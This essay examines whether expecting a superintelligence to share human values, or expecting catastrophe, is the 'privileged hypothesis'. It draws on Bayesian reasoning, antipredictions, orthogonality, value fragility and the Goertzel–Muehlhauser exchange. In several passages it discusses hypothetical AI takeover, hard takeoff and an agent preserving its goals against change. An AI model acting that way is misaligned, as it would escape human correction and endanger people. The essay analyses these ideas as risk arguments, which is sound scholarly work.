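# Privileging the hypothesis in AI risk arguments: is a superintelligence with human values the special assumption?

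## Priors, antipredictions and the fallacy of privileging a hypothesis

Privileging the hypothesis is the mistake of singling out one hypothesis among many without evidence that favors it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), named the mistake in 2009, and people who argue about whether advanced AI will destroy humanity have accused each other of it ever since. One side argues that a very capable machine could have an enormous variety of goals, so anyone who expects it to share human values is singling out a small part of that range without evidence. Critics answer that catastrophe is also a particular outcome, and that nobody has produced evidence that makes it likely. Others doubt that anyone can say what a neutral starting probability would be.

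Both accusations appear in a late-2010 exchange that began with Ben Goertzel's essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. Goertzel (2010) attacked the belief, which he kept meeting among people around the Institute, that anyone who builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's) without a provably safe design will very probably bring the human race to an involuntary end. He was building his own AGI system, OpenCog, with seed money that came partly from the Institute, and he was still one of its advisors.

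A post under the same title (2010) brought extracts to LessWrong, a forum for debate about rationality and AI, where they started a long argument in the comments. One commenter complained that the estimates behind the Scary Idea hardly depended on evidence, so comparing them was just comparing priors, which seemed a poor basis for telling people what to do. The commenter did not want the idea ignored, but said it privileged a hypothesis. Another disagreed, saying that expecting a superintelligence to optimise for our specific values would be the privileged hypothesis, and that the Scary Idea is only the claim that something else will most likely happen.

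It's a neat reversal, and whether it works depends on what a prior is and how much evidence it takes to shift one.

### Bayes' rule and the price of a name

A prior is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before taking into account the evidence under discussion. How far a piece of evidence ought to move it depends on the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable that evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Bayes' rule combines the two, most simply in terms of odds:

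$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The tutorial *Bayes’ rule, odds form* illustrates this with suspects from the board game Clue. The investigator initially thinks Miss Scarlet is twice as likely as Professor Plum to be the murderer, so the odds on Plum are 1 to 2. The investigator then learns that the killer used a lead pipe. If Plum committed a murder, he would use a pipe about 60% of the time, and Scarlet about 6%, so the likelihood ratio is 10 to 1. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio puts the odds on Plum at 10 to 2, or 5 to 1. Doctors use the same calculation. In Harvard's *Bayes Theorem with Odds and LR's*, Myriam Hunink applies it to patients with a tick bite and suspected Lyme disease.

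The rule compares only the hypotheses that someone has listed. In another example from the same tutorial, three suspects have prior probabilities of 80%, 8% and 4%, and the odds among them stay the same however the remaining 8% is divided among everybody else. Being able to ignore the unlisted hypotheses is convenient when they hold 8% of the probability, but it can mislead people when they hold nearly all of it. Yudkowsky's *Privileging the Hypothesis* (2009) is about people who make this mistake.

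In Yudkowsky's story, police in a town of a million people are investigating a stabbing with no fingerprints and no witnesses. A detective says they have no idea who did it, but suggests considering Mortimer Q. Snodgrass because it could have been him. Yudkowsky then imagines three detectives who each propose a personal enemy: brown-haired Mortimer, black-haired Frederick and blonde Helen. When a witness reports seeing a brown-haired person leave the scene, the police conclude that Mortimer did it.

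Suppose a third of the town has brown hair. The sighting then roughly triples Mortimer's probability, from one in a million to three in a million. It is decisive only if the three named people are the only suspects. The police reasoned correctly about the three, but their error was to narrow a million suspects to three before they had any evidence.

The evidence they skipped can be measured. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains that taking logarithms of the odds turns the multiplication in the rule into addition, so each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds. Twenty doublings multiply the odds by 1,048,576, so it takes about 20 bits to raise one resident in a million to even odds, and a detective who pulls a name out of a hat has no evidence at all.

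Yudkowsky imagines a diamond in one of a billion boxes and detectors that each give one bit of evidence. Narrowing the billion boxes down to ten good candidates takes 27 bits, since 27 halvings leave between seven and eight boxes. If the ten candidates are equally likely, four more bits raise the odds for the right box from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%. So 27 of the 31 bits go into finding the boxes worth considering, which he calls "locating the hypothesis". This step is easy to overlook because arguments usually begin after someone has done it, or after everyone has agreed to act as if someone had.

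The same point came up elsewhere in the thread on Goertzel's essay. A commenter had argued that a superintelligence would see the advantage of long cooperation with humans, and kept finding considerations that fitted this conclusion. Another commenter compared him to an investigator who picks a man at random from the phone book, calls him, and reports that he has no alibi. If every murderer and half of all innocent people lack an alibi, this is one bit of evidence, which raises the probability that the man is the murderer from one in a million to two in a million.

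### Unearned attention and unearned probability

The term "privileging the hypothesis" is used for two different faults. *Privileging The Hypothesis*, a LessWrong reference entry by Yudkowsky and Nesov, defines it as singling out a hypothesis when the evidence is too thin to justify looking at that one in particular. By this definition the detective is at fault even if he gives Mortimer exactly one chance in a million. Yudkowsky is this strict because people look for confirmation, and once they are thinking about an idea they treat it as a contender and count any evidence against its rivals as progress for it. In large answer spaces, he writes, "attention without evidence is more than halfway to belief without evidence". He also thinks that a more complicated proposition, which needs more evidence to be believed, should take more work even to be considered.

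The other mistake is to give a hypothesis a probability that the evidence doesn't support, however little time one spends on it. Someone who has barely thought about Mortimer and tells a reporter "thirty percent, maybe" has made this mistake but not the first.

It matters for AI because high stakes can justify paying attention to a hypothesis without making it more probable. An engineer designing a dam may spend weeks on a flood to which she gives a 1% chance, because it would drown the valley. The detective story is an awkward model for arguments about extinction because its stakes are the same whether the murderer is Mortimer or his neighbour. The serious disagreement about AI catastrophe is over its probability. A person can think that it deserves years of study and also that the people who call it likely have skipped most of the 27 bits of evidence. The first commenter in the 2010 exchange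 held roughly this position. So did Goertzel, who accepted AGI as a potential existential risk but insisted that showing something scary is possible is very different from showing it is likely.

Yudkowsky describes one way that people come to give a hypothesis more probability than the evidence supports. A creationist finds a disputed point in evolutionary theory, observes that scientists are unsure, and concludes that maybe intelligent design is right. But the scientists are unsure which naturalistic account of evolution is correct. Their doubt gives no reason to look outside that range of theories, let alone to settle on one particular designer. Yudkowsky uses the verb "slop" for the way doubt within one set of theories spills over into support for a favoured hypothesis outside it.

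He makes the same complaint about single-world quantum mechanics, the view that a measurement has only one outcome and the alternatives do not continue to exist in other branches of reality. The complaint is more open to dispute here. *Why Many-Worlds Is Not The Rationally Favored Interpretation*, from September 2009, is among the earliest posts that the LessWrong copy of *Privileging the Hypothesis* lists as linking to it. Accusing someone of extending doubt beyond the normal space of hypotheses requires agreement about what that space is. Biologists have that agreement about evolution, but people who argue about AI do not. That may be why people keep making the charge, since the same list includes posts on AI risk from January 2024 and June 2025.

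### Indifference and antipredictions

The principle of indifference is an old rule for setting a prior when there is no evidence. It gives possibilities equal probability when nothing is known that favours any of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* discusses it together with John Maynard Keynes's idea of probability as a logical concept. To use the rule, one has to decide what counts as one possibility.

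Yudkowsky (2008), in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, illustrates the difficulty with a news story about a new national lottery in Australia. An interviewer asked a man on the street what he thought his chances were, and he said "fifty-fifty", since either he'd win or he wouldn't. He was applying the principle of indifference to the wrong division of the possibilities. "Win" and "not win" sound like equally simple descriptions, but "win" covers only one combination of balls and "not win" covers all the rest. A draw of six balls from 45, for example, has 8,145,060 possible combinations.

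If you tell the man that he won't win, he may well protest that you have no evidence and can't prove it. Yudkowsky calls a statement like yours an antiprediction, which is a claim that sounds bold but only denies a narrow possibility, and so stays close to a spread-out prior. It sounds bold because the listener has focused on that one possibility until it seemed as likely as all the others combined.

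His other examples come from television science fiction, where many aliens walk on two legs and have five fingers on each hand and eyes where ours are. "They won't look like humans" is an antiprediction, and he thinks "they won't have a sense of humour" is one too. A human listener hears the second as an oddly specific forecast, as if it added a special no-humour feature to a normal mind, but Yudkowsky takes it to mean only that the alien is outside the small fraction of possible minds that have humour. In the 2010 reply, the second commenter made the same argument with a superintelligence in place of the alien and human values in place of humour.

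An antiprediction needs a space of possibilities, a measure on that space, and a target that is narrow under that measure. The measure assigns weights to the possibilities, which defines what "most" of them means. A lottery has all three. The possible combinations are known, the winning ticket is one of them, and the drawing machine mixes the balls so that each combination is about equally likely. Equal weights are right for the lottery because we know a good deal about how the machine works, not because we are ignorant of the outcome.

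With minds, each part is open to challenge, and readers of the 2008 essay challenged it in the comments. One objected that listing attributes and treating each as an axis of a space doesn't show which combinations could be built out of actual atoms. Another thought humour was more likely in a strange mind than Yudkowsky did, because useful traits will turn up repeatedly and humans probably have a good share of them. Even rhyme, which looks like a quirk, makes verse easier to remember for creatures whose memory works by association. A third reader replied that there must be many other ways to solve whatever problem humour solves, and that a solitary mind would have no use for it. The argument is now about what sort of process makes the minds and which traits it tends to produce, and the size of the space can't settle that.

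The measure can do even more damage, as one of Yudkowsky's examples shows. He asks whether an AI could go from below human ability to above it in less than a week. He points out that a week, though it sounds absurdly short, is about 10^49 times the Planck time, the shortest interval that physicists ordinarily consider. He argues that nothing is special about the range between a week and a century on a logarithmic scale running from the Planck time to the age of the universe, so a self-improving AI will probably take less than a week or more than a century. Spreading probability evenly over that scale puts about 80% below a week and only about 6% between a week and a century. But spreading it evenly over plain years across the same range puts all except one part in roughly 140 million above a century. Either choice yields a startling antiprediction, and the two contradict each other. Yudkowsky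 concedes that this is "a pretty naive version" of his argument about speed, and philosophers have long known that indifference can give conflicting answers.

He also admits that an antiprediction is a fallback for when there is no record of past outcomes. If he had seen how things turned out on a hundred planets in our situation, he writes, he would be talking about that instead.

It can leave people quite confident, to judge by a wager in the same comments. A reader predicted that someone would build a superintelligent AI without giving any thought to whether it was friendly, and that the world would not end. Yudkowsky offered to take $10 immediately and pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if that happened. The reader posted the money, and Yudkowsky confirmed the bet. Ignoring interest and the fun of betting, those terms break even at a probability of 1%. But that is the probability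 of both parts of the prediction coming true, so someone who expected every builder to be careful could also have taken Yudkowsky's side.

### Value match and human-compatible goals

A superintelligence is an AI that vastly exceeds human beings in what the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* calls optimization power, which is roughly the ability to shape the world to fit one's preferences, over a very wide range of possible preferences and environments. The definition leaves open what the AI's preferences are. They belong to its goal system, meaning whatever in it determines which outcomes it steers towards. The dialogue gives the example of a machine whose final goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. Such a machine would simply be extremely good at solving it.

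An existential catastrophe here means an outcome in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Goertzel is referring only to extinction when he grants that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. His word "involuntary" also matters, because he would like to become more than human himself and wants others to have that chance, as long as people who prefer to stay as they are can do so.

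An AI's goals can be good for people in two different ways. In a value match, the AI's goals agree with human values closely enough that people would endorse the world it would bring about. Human-compatible goals meet a much weaker standard. They leave people alive and in control of their future, whether or not they amount to a value match. Suppose the machine working on the Riemann hypothesis is content with its one computer and switches itself off when it finds a proof. People would be safe from it, even though it doesn't share their values and has no interest in anything they care about apart from one theorem. If it instead wanted to turn all available matter into computing hardware, its goals would be neither a value match nor human-compatible.

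The second commenter's antiprediction is about value match. Suppose that it succeeds completely, with a suitable space and a defensible measure, and puts the probability of a value match at one in a thousand. A value match is also human-compatible (unless people would endorse a world that they no longer live in or control), so

$$P(\text{value match}) \le P(\text{human-compatible goals}) \le 1$$

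and the probability that the AI's goals leave people alive and in charge could still be anything from one in a thousand up to certainty. The narrowness of the smaller target puts no ceiling on the size of the larger one. Nor does the gap rescue the first commenter. If human-compatible goals are rare as well, then catastrophe is the wide region and to predict it is no more presumptuous than telling the man in Australia that he won't win. Which of these is the case depends on what a superintelligence with goals unlike ours would do about the people who share a planet with it, and neither commenter had argued for an answer to that.

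## The view that expecting human values needs special justification

The second commenter was relying on an argument that Yudkowsky had spread over many essays in 2008 and 2009, and parts of which the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In the terms its holders use, it goes roughly like this:

1. Possible minds vary enormously, and all human minds lie close together in one small part of the range.
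2. Intelligence does not fix goals. A mind can be extremely good at getting what it wants, whatever it wants.
3. Human values are complex, and they are also fragile, because losing any one of several parts would spoil nearly everything people hope for from the future.
4. Values exist in a mind only because something put them there.

Proponents of this view conclude that an AI will lack human values unless some process is directed at producing those values and succeeds. To them, someone who expects an AI to share human values but can't name such a process is like the detective who suggests Mortimer as a suspect without evidence.

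### Many possible minds, and many possible goals

Yudkowsky calls the set of all possible minds "mind design space." In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), he pictures it as a sphere with all humans inside a tiny dot, since members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much from one another. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, so he thinks the word "AI" is about as informative as a word for everything that isn't a duck.

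He also argues from the number of possible minds. Even if we count only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, any claim about all of them has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false. Any claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes the point with a billion yes-or-no design choices, which give 2^1,000,000,000 designs.

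The size of the space of possible minds is a good argument against both the claim that every intelligent machine must be kind and the claim that none could be. Yudkowsky warns against both. A space that large almost certainly contains minds with human values, and Arbital notes that builders who dislike a property of most designs can look for an exception. We can therefore use the size of the space to judge what could exist, but not how probable it is that people will build it.

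The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (a goal that an agent wants for its own sake). Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, with a logically possible agent at almost every point. He allows a few exceptions: a very unintelligent system may be unable to have complicated motives, and an agent that strongly wants to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long. But a highly intelligent AI could still have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of making as many paperclips as possible. The "paperclip maximizer" has since become the standard example of a capable machine with a pointless goal.

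Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice. He also says that the thesis doesn't make a superintelligence's behaviour unpredictable. People who quote it as though it showed that a superintelligence will probably have strange goals are claiming more than he did. That conclusion needs other support, most of which comes from the third premise.

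### Losing one part of human value

Yudkowsky argues for that premise in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines a mind with almost the whole of human morality except boredom, meaning the desire not to repeat the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Another mind has all the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care what they are about, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't quite know whether this third kind of mind is possible. He considers each of these futures close to worthless, though each mind lacks only one thing. He claims that more than one such omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

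His examples are persuasive, but they assume a mind that controls everything and never stops optimising. A commenter made this point under the essay, in the thread that opens with *What is human morals and metamorals?*. He or she agreed that relentlessly pursuing an imprecise goal would make the universe dull, but thought this could happen only if one system gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over everything else. Another commenter wrote that there is plenty of variation inside the human dot, and that a future built from a weighted sum of everybody's morality might still horrify him. If small differences in values are ruinous, the differences between people's values would seem to be ruinous too.

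How improbable a good outcome seems also depends on what one considers good. In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith extends the charge of privileging the hypothesis from AI to any claim that some part of the world is good. He uses the example of a shaken box of sand. If only a sandcastle counts as good, the result probably isn't good, but if good means the absence of suffering, the best guess is that it is, since sand doesn't suffer. By this reasoning, someone who cares only about preventing suffering starts out optimistic, at least before looking at the evidence. Yudkowsky counts few arrangements as good, so his prior is pessimistic, but Carlsmith adds that "not good" in this sense mostly means neutral, because being actively bad also requires a particular arrangement.

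The underlying rule is roughly that "most hypotheses on which things are a particular way are false". Carlsmith acknowledges that this is vague and that "particular" may just mean "improbable". A prior over descriptions makes the idea more precise but has its own problems.

### Why human goals look like the default

Proponents of this view say many people find its conclusion odd because human goals are the only ones we know from the inside, so they seem like the default. Our sense of how much minds can differ comes from comparing people with other people. Bostrom points out that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, but that someone looking at their brains side by side might be unable to tell which was whose.

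Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky: old science fiction magazine covers that show a monstrous insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently treated attractiveness as a property of the woman herself and never asked what a giant insect would find attractive. Bostrom thinks an AI could be stranger than the insect. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and perhaps offspring, and a social one might resent free-riders, but a machine need not care about any of these.

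Yudkowsky argues that even people who don't insist on human values tend to assume some of them. In *Value is Fragile* he answers a cosmopolitan critic who is happy to leave the future to beings quite unlike us, as long as they find value in their own pursuits. He says he would be delighted with a galaxy full of incomprehensible aliens, but that the critic has already assumed beings who are conscious, enjoy themselves and don't repeat one experience forever. Those are human preferences too, but they are so familiar that the critic doesn't notice assuming them.

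This explains how someone could come to expect human goals in a machine without any evidence. It doesn't show that the expectation is wrong, because a belief formed without evidence can still be true. As Carlsmith reads him, Yudkowsky also attributes much optimism to wishful thinking. Carlsmith rightly calls that an empirical claim.

### The price of a hundred extra bits

To get from "complex" to "improbable" one needs a prior that penalises complexity. A common choice halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in its shortest description. If $L(G)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of a goal system $G$, then

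$$P(G) \propto 2^{-L(G)}$$

This fixes what "most goal systems" means, so anyone who disputes the measure can dispute everything that follows. But suppose we accept it, and suppose that a goal system matching human values takes 100 more bits to describe than one that only wants paperclips. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{human values})}{P(\text{paperclips})} = 2^{-100} \approx \frac{1}{1.27 \times 10^{30}}$$

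The 100-bit figure is invented, since nobody has measured how long a description of human values would be. The ratio also compares only two goal systems, whereas the chance of a value match is the sum of the probabilities of every goal system that people would be content with. If a thousand goal systems with equally long descriptions qualified, they would close about ten bits of the gap, leaving about 90 for design or training to make up.

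People overcome a factor of 2^100 all the time. A string of 30 random digits has about 100 bits of information, so a blind guess would match it once in 10^30 tries, yet a person can easily copy it out correctly. Carlsmith makes the same point with his own name. Most people aren't called Joe, but his saying that he is gives you enough evidence to believe it.

Once a process connects the AI's goals to ours, the chance of success depends on how accurate that process is, and the original 2^100 no longer enters the calculation. Suppose the builders have to get 100 yes-or-no features right, and that mistakes are independent. If they are 99% reliable on each feature, they get all of them right 37% of the time. At 90%, the chance is about one in 38,000. Fragility matters because it requires every feature to be right. If a single mistake were harmless, the chance of success at 99% reliability would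 be 74%.

Human values presumably had a very low prior probability themselves. The economist Robin Hanson asked in the thread whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce them. Yudkowsky replied that the path evolution took looks fortunate only because we judge it by the values it gave us. I take it that a long evolutionary history was bound to produce *some* complicated set of values, and it produced ours. A second, unconnected process would be unlikely to arrive at the same set.

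Another commenter doubted that human values are really complex. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a scoring function with 8,000 parts. If someone deleted them all, an engineer who knew that the machine was supposed to win at chess could build something equally good. The commenter suggested that human values might likewise be a long list of details serving a short goal. The reply was that such a replacement wouldn't satisfy a Deep Blue that valued the 8,000 parts for their own sake, whether or not they helped it win. I think the reply succeeds. People want friendship even when it does nothing for their genes, so a short description of what shaped human values is not a short description of the values.

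### Builders do not draw minds at random

The most natural objection is that people will build the AI, directly or through machines they have built, and will want it to be useful to people, so it won't be a random pick from all possible AIs. Their intention is the kind of process the argument requires. Similarly, explaining why a car's airbags protect the driver doesn't require a theory of all possible cars, because the manufacturer fitted them for that purpose.

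Bostrom accepts the principle. He lists ways to predict what a superintelligence will do, starting with its designers' intentions, since competent designers will give it the goal they want it to have. Another is inheritance, since a machine copied in detail from a human brain might keep that person's motives. He urges caution here because the copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt those motives. In either case, we should update a prior over all possible minds once we know who is building the machine and how.

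A machine acts on its builder's intentions only if the builder manages to put them into it. An airbag serves one value in one situation that its designer anticipated, and a builder could make a thousand such devices without giving any of them a general concern for people. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal than one with human-like values. Many builders won't try to give an AI human values, because they want a system that designs drugs or predicts share prices.

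Yudkowsky argued in 2016 that aligning a superhuman AI is difficult, after the economist Bryan Caplan asked people who lose sleep over one particular disaster why others don't keep them awake. Yudkowsky compared the task with sending a probe to Neptune. Engineers can test the probe on Earth, but conditions on the way are different, and they can send a software fix only if the antenna still works. He also compared it with cryptography. When designers forbid one harmful course of action, a powerful search may find a similar one that they forgot to forbid. These are reasons to expect a low accuracy per feature, but he gives no figure, and the analogies can't provide one.

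By 2025 the argument hardly relied on the random draw. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They stress that engineers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. A training procedure adjusts an enormous number of internal parameters until the system performs well, and nobody specifies the goals that result. They compare this to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who passed on their genes and ended up producing people who eat ice cream and invented sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. Someone who knew only what selection rewarded would have had trouble predicting either outcome.

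This restatement is more likely to survive the objection about builders. On this version, the builders have intentions and a method, but the method leaves many goals open, of which the intended one is a small part. The argument now depends mainly on the fourth premise rather than the first, so what matters is how training works in existing neural networks, and the size of mind design space matters little. The claim in the title is much stronger than the absence of a value match, and it needs further premises about what an AI with other goals would do.

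Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, uses the phrase "privileging the hypothesis" in nearly the opposite direction. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he asks how a language model comes to solve a difficult maths problem, using partly made-up figures. A model with random settings might succeed with probability 10^-50. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text that people wrote, might raise that to 0.1%, and later stages of training might raise it to 30%. He describes pretraining as the step that privileges the hypothesis. On his numbers it supplies about 156 bits, compared with about eight from all later training.

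The model has a vast amount of human text as evidence, so this isn't a fallacy. In the 2009 essay's terms, it would be *locating* the hypothesis. It also matters for the argument about values, because a system that gets its abilities by imitating people may also pick up some of their habits and desires. Byrnes thinks that's largely why current language models seem nice. He expects later AI to learn mainly from rewards, without imitation, and to be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it.

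His reason is that learning about people isn't the same as caring about them. If you watch Ahmed wait in a queue and get an ice cream, you learn what he wants and how to get one yourself. You'll join the queue if you already like ice cream, but nothing you saw makes you want Ahmed to be happy. A superintelligence could therefore have an excellent description of human values while its goals still lacked the 100 bits. Even so, Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about the technical problem, and he lists the narrowness of the target as one of three things they appear to disagree about.

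### Traits that any mind might find useful

Expecting human values may need less justification than the argument supposes, because some of them are useful to almost anyone. Carl Shulman defended humour and rhyme in the comments on *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, and his point that useful traits tend to recur applies to other traits too.

*Value is Fragile* argues that a successful mind need not share human boredom. One might expect any such mind to dislike repetition, because a creature that never tries anything new will miss better options. The paper responds with a standard problem from AI, the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Suppose an agent that only wants money has a million pulls on ten slot machines with different fixed odds. It should use some thousands of pulls to find out which machine pays best, then stay at that machine for the rest, since pulls on any other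 would earn less on average. A person would find this unbearable, because human boredom is a desire for novelty for its own sake, which continues after exploring has stopped being useful.

A reader in the comment thread thought evolution might easily produce the human version, since a creature that explores forever could be simpler to build than one that explores for a while and then stops. The likely result therefore depends again on the process that produces the mind. Another comment rates the chance that an evolved alien species would have something like pleasure and pain as high, human-style boredom as medium and a sense of humour as low. For a paperclip maximizer built by careless programmers, the ratings are medium, low and low. Another reader fairly complained that the reasons were missing. The only reason given for the aliens' high rating on pleasure and pain is that natural selection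 would produce learning from reward more easily than planning from consequences.

*In Praise of Boredom*, also by Yudkowsky, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. He says that losing any of them would lose most of the value of the future, but that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved just these three. More possible minds would meet that standard than would have an exact copy of human morality, which makes the hundred-bit example look severe.

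Sympathy matters most to anyone hoping to live alongside a superintelligence, but how useful it would be to the superintelligence depends on circumstances. A commenter on the 2016 exchange with Caplan argued that people tend to be nice within their own groups because they depend on one another and compete with other groups. A superintelligence that didn't depend on us wouldn't face that pressure. Shulman's point is therefore a stronger reason to expect traits that help a mind cope with the world in general than traits that would make it care about us.

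### Whether a superintelligence would discover morality

One could also hope that a superintelligence would work out what is right and do it, whatever goals it started with. For its values to match human values this way, there must be moral truths that a sufficiently intelligent mind can find, and finding them must motivate it to act, as moral internalism holds. People would also have to be glad to see it act on those truths.

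Bostrom replies that by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning around his preference, which would make him highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Similarly, even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could lack whatever it takes to understand them and still plan better than any human.

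Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to this reasoning in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021). They argue that the standard case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis relies on the instrumental sense, which takes goals as given. But the prediction that AI will surpass us and escape our control relies on general intelligence of the kind humans have, which they take to include the ability to think about which goals are worth pursuing. If the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, they don't combine into a valid argument.

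This is a serious objection, because Bostrom's argument relies heavily on his definition. Still, a machine that can reconsider its goals has to judge them by some standard. Bostrom points out that an agent normally has a reason to keep its final goals, since it's more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. A paperclip maximizer deciding whether to keep wanting paperclips would notice that stopping leads to fewer paperclips. But he allows that an agent might change its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, or because one of its goals is to become compassionate. He also notes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because we don't know precisely what they are. If a superintelligence had goals as unsettled as ours, reflection could change them a lot. Müller and Cannon would need to show that a system can't become dangerously capable unless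 its goals are that unsettled, and I don't think they have.

Carlsmith applies the charge of privileging the hypothesis to moral realists, in particular those who believe in objective moral facts outside the natural world. If those facts have no influence on nature, evolution gave us our moral intuitions without any contact with them, and a person who trusts those intuitions is privileging a hypothesis just as much as a paperclip maximizer that trusts its own. If we instead learn the facts through reason, then aliens and AIs should come to agree with us about morality once everyone is clever enough, much as we expect them to agree with us about mathematics. That would be a great comfort, but it's a bold prediction. Many realists prefer an intermediate view, on which an AI would know what is good but might not care. That view is no more reassuring than Yudkowsky's, since he also expects a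 superintelligence to know what humans mean by "good".

The hope also assumes that moral discovery would lead towards human values. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that our moral beliefs lose their support once we see that evolution shaped them for reasons unconnected with truth. These arguments support drastic revisions to human values, so an AI that took them seriously could reason itself into abandoning the human values its builders had worked hard to give it.

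Yudkowsky acknowledged that he could be wrong about this. His 2016 letter to Caplan lists surprises that could explain a happy outcome from advanced AI, including moral internalism turning out to be true. Caplan didn't argue for moral internalism in reply. He agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", and said that the rest of the premise was too full of jargon for him to be sure. But he disputed its importance. No creature is automatically nice, he wrote, and humanity certainly isn't, so this seemed a flimsy reason to worry. He thought Yudkowsky's conclusion required a different premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being *dangerously* un-nice.

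## The view that expecting catastrophe needs special justification

If Caplan was right, the case for doom requires more than an AI that lacks human values. Someone must build a machine that could overpower humanity, its goals must give it a reason to try, the people in charge must miss the problem or fail to fix it, and the attempt must succeed. Critics conclude that catastrophe is also a particular outcome, and that anyone who expects it needs evidence for everything it requires.

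### Goertzel's four premises

In 2010 Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear argument for the Scary Idea, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He put one together himself from things that people around the Singularity Institute had said to him:

1. A random mind from the space of all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
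2. Human value is complex and fragile, so even an AGI with roughly human values would probably drift quickly into something with little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely. The system would improve itself repeatedly and become vastly more intelligent, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless a hard takeoff starts from a provably friendly design, it will very probably produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

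Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from these premises, but he didn't accept them. He found the first reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that would make a mind reluctant to crush others. He doubted the second because human values have changed throughout history, already take many forms, and seemed to him fairly robust. He considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress up to that point to be gradual. He had no strong sense of how probable the fourth premise was, and thought it would depend on features of the AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early systems.

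His objection to fragility is the weakest of these. The changes he had in mind all took place in human brains, whereas Yudkowsky was asking what happens when a mind lacks something all those brains have, such as boredom. His doubt about the fourth premise is more serious, because that premise contains nearly the whole conclusion. The first premise supports the fourth only if building an AGI resembles drawing a mind at random.

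Goertzel pressed this point in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, a 2012 written exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director. Goertzel recalls a class at Rutgers University where Anna Salamon, a guest lecturer, said that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it with care and bring it into society. By his account, she fell back on saying that the risk was at least non-zero, so it was better to be safe than sorry.

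Goertzel had had much the same conversation with several other people from the Institute. He asked the Institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied that the view was common at the Institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He planned to write one for whatever he still believed after working through the details.

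A reader of the dialogue thought the argument was already simple and direct. The reader's version adds that the AI's goals become fixed during a hard takeoff, but it is still a chain of claims, and Goertzel had asked for support for the links.

In the second part of the dialogue, Muehlhauser and Goertzel argued about the orthogonality thesis. Goertzel proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", on which particular levels of intelligence tend in practice to go with particular kinds of goals. He didn't care which combinations were possible in principle. He thought a superintelligence would be very unlikely to want to turn the universe into images of Mickey Mouse, because such a goal is "out of sync with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied by appealing to the complexity of human values.

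Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument for his thesis and that his hopes for OpenCog went beyond his reasons. He could defend only the claim that a well-raised OpenCog *might* turn out benevolent. His demand that the Institute provide evidence therefore counts equally against his own optimism.

### Carlsmith's six conditions

The critics' main point is an application of the conjunction rule:

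$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

The second factor is the probability of B if A is true. It can't be greater than 1, so adding a requirement can lower the probability of an outcome but never raise it. Extra details can make a story more convincing while making it less probable.

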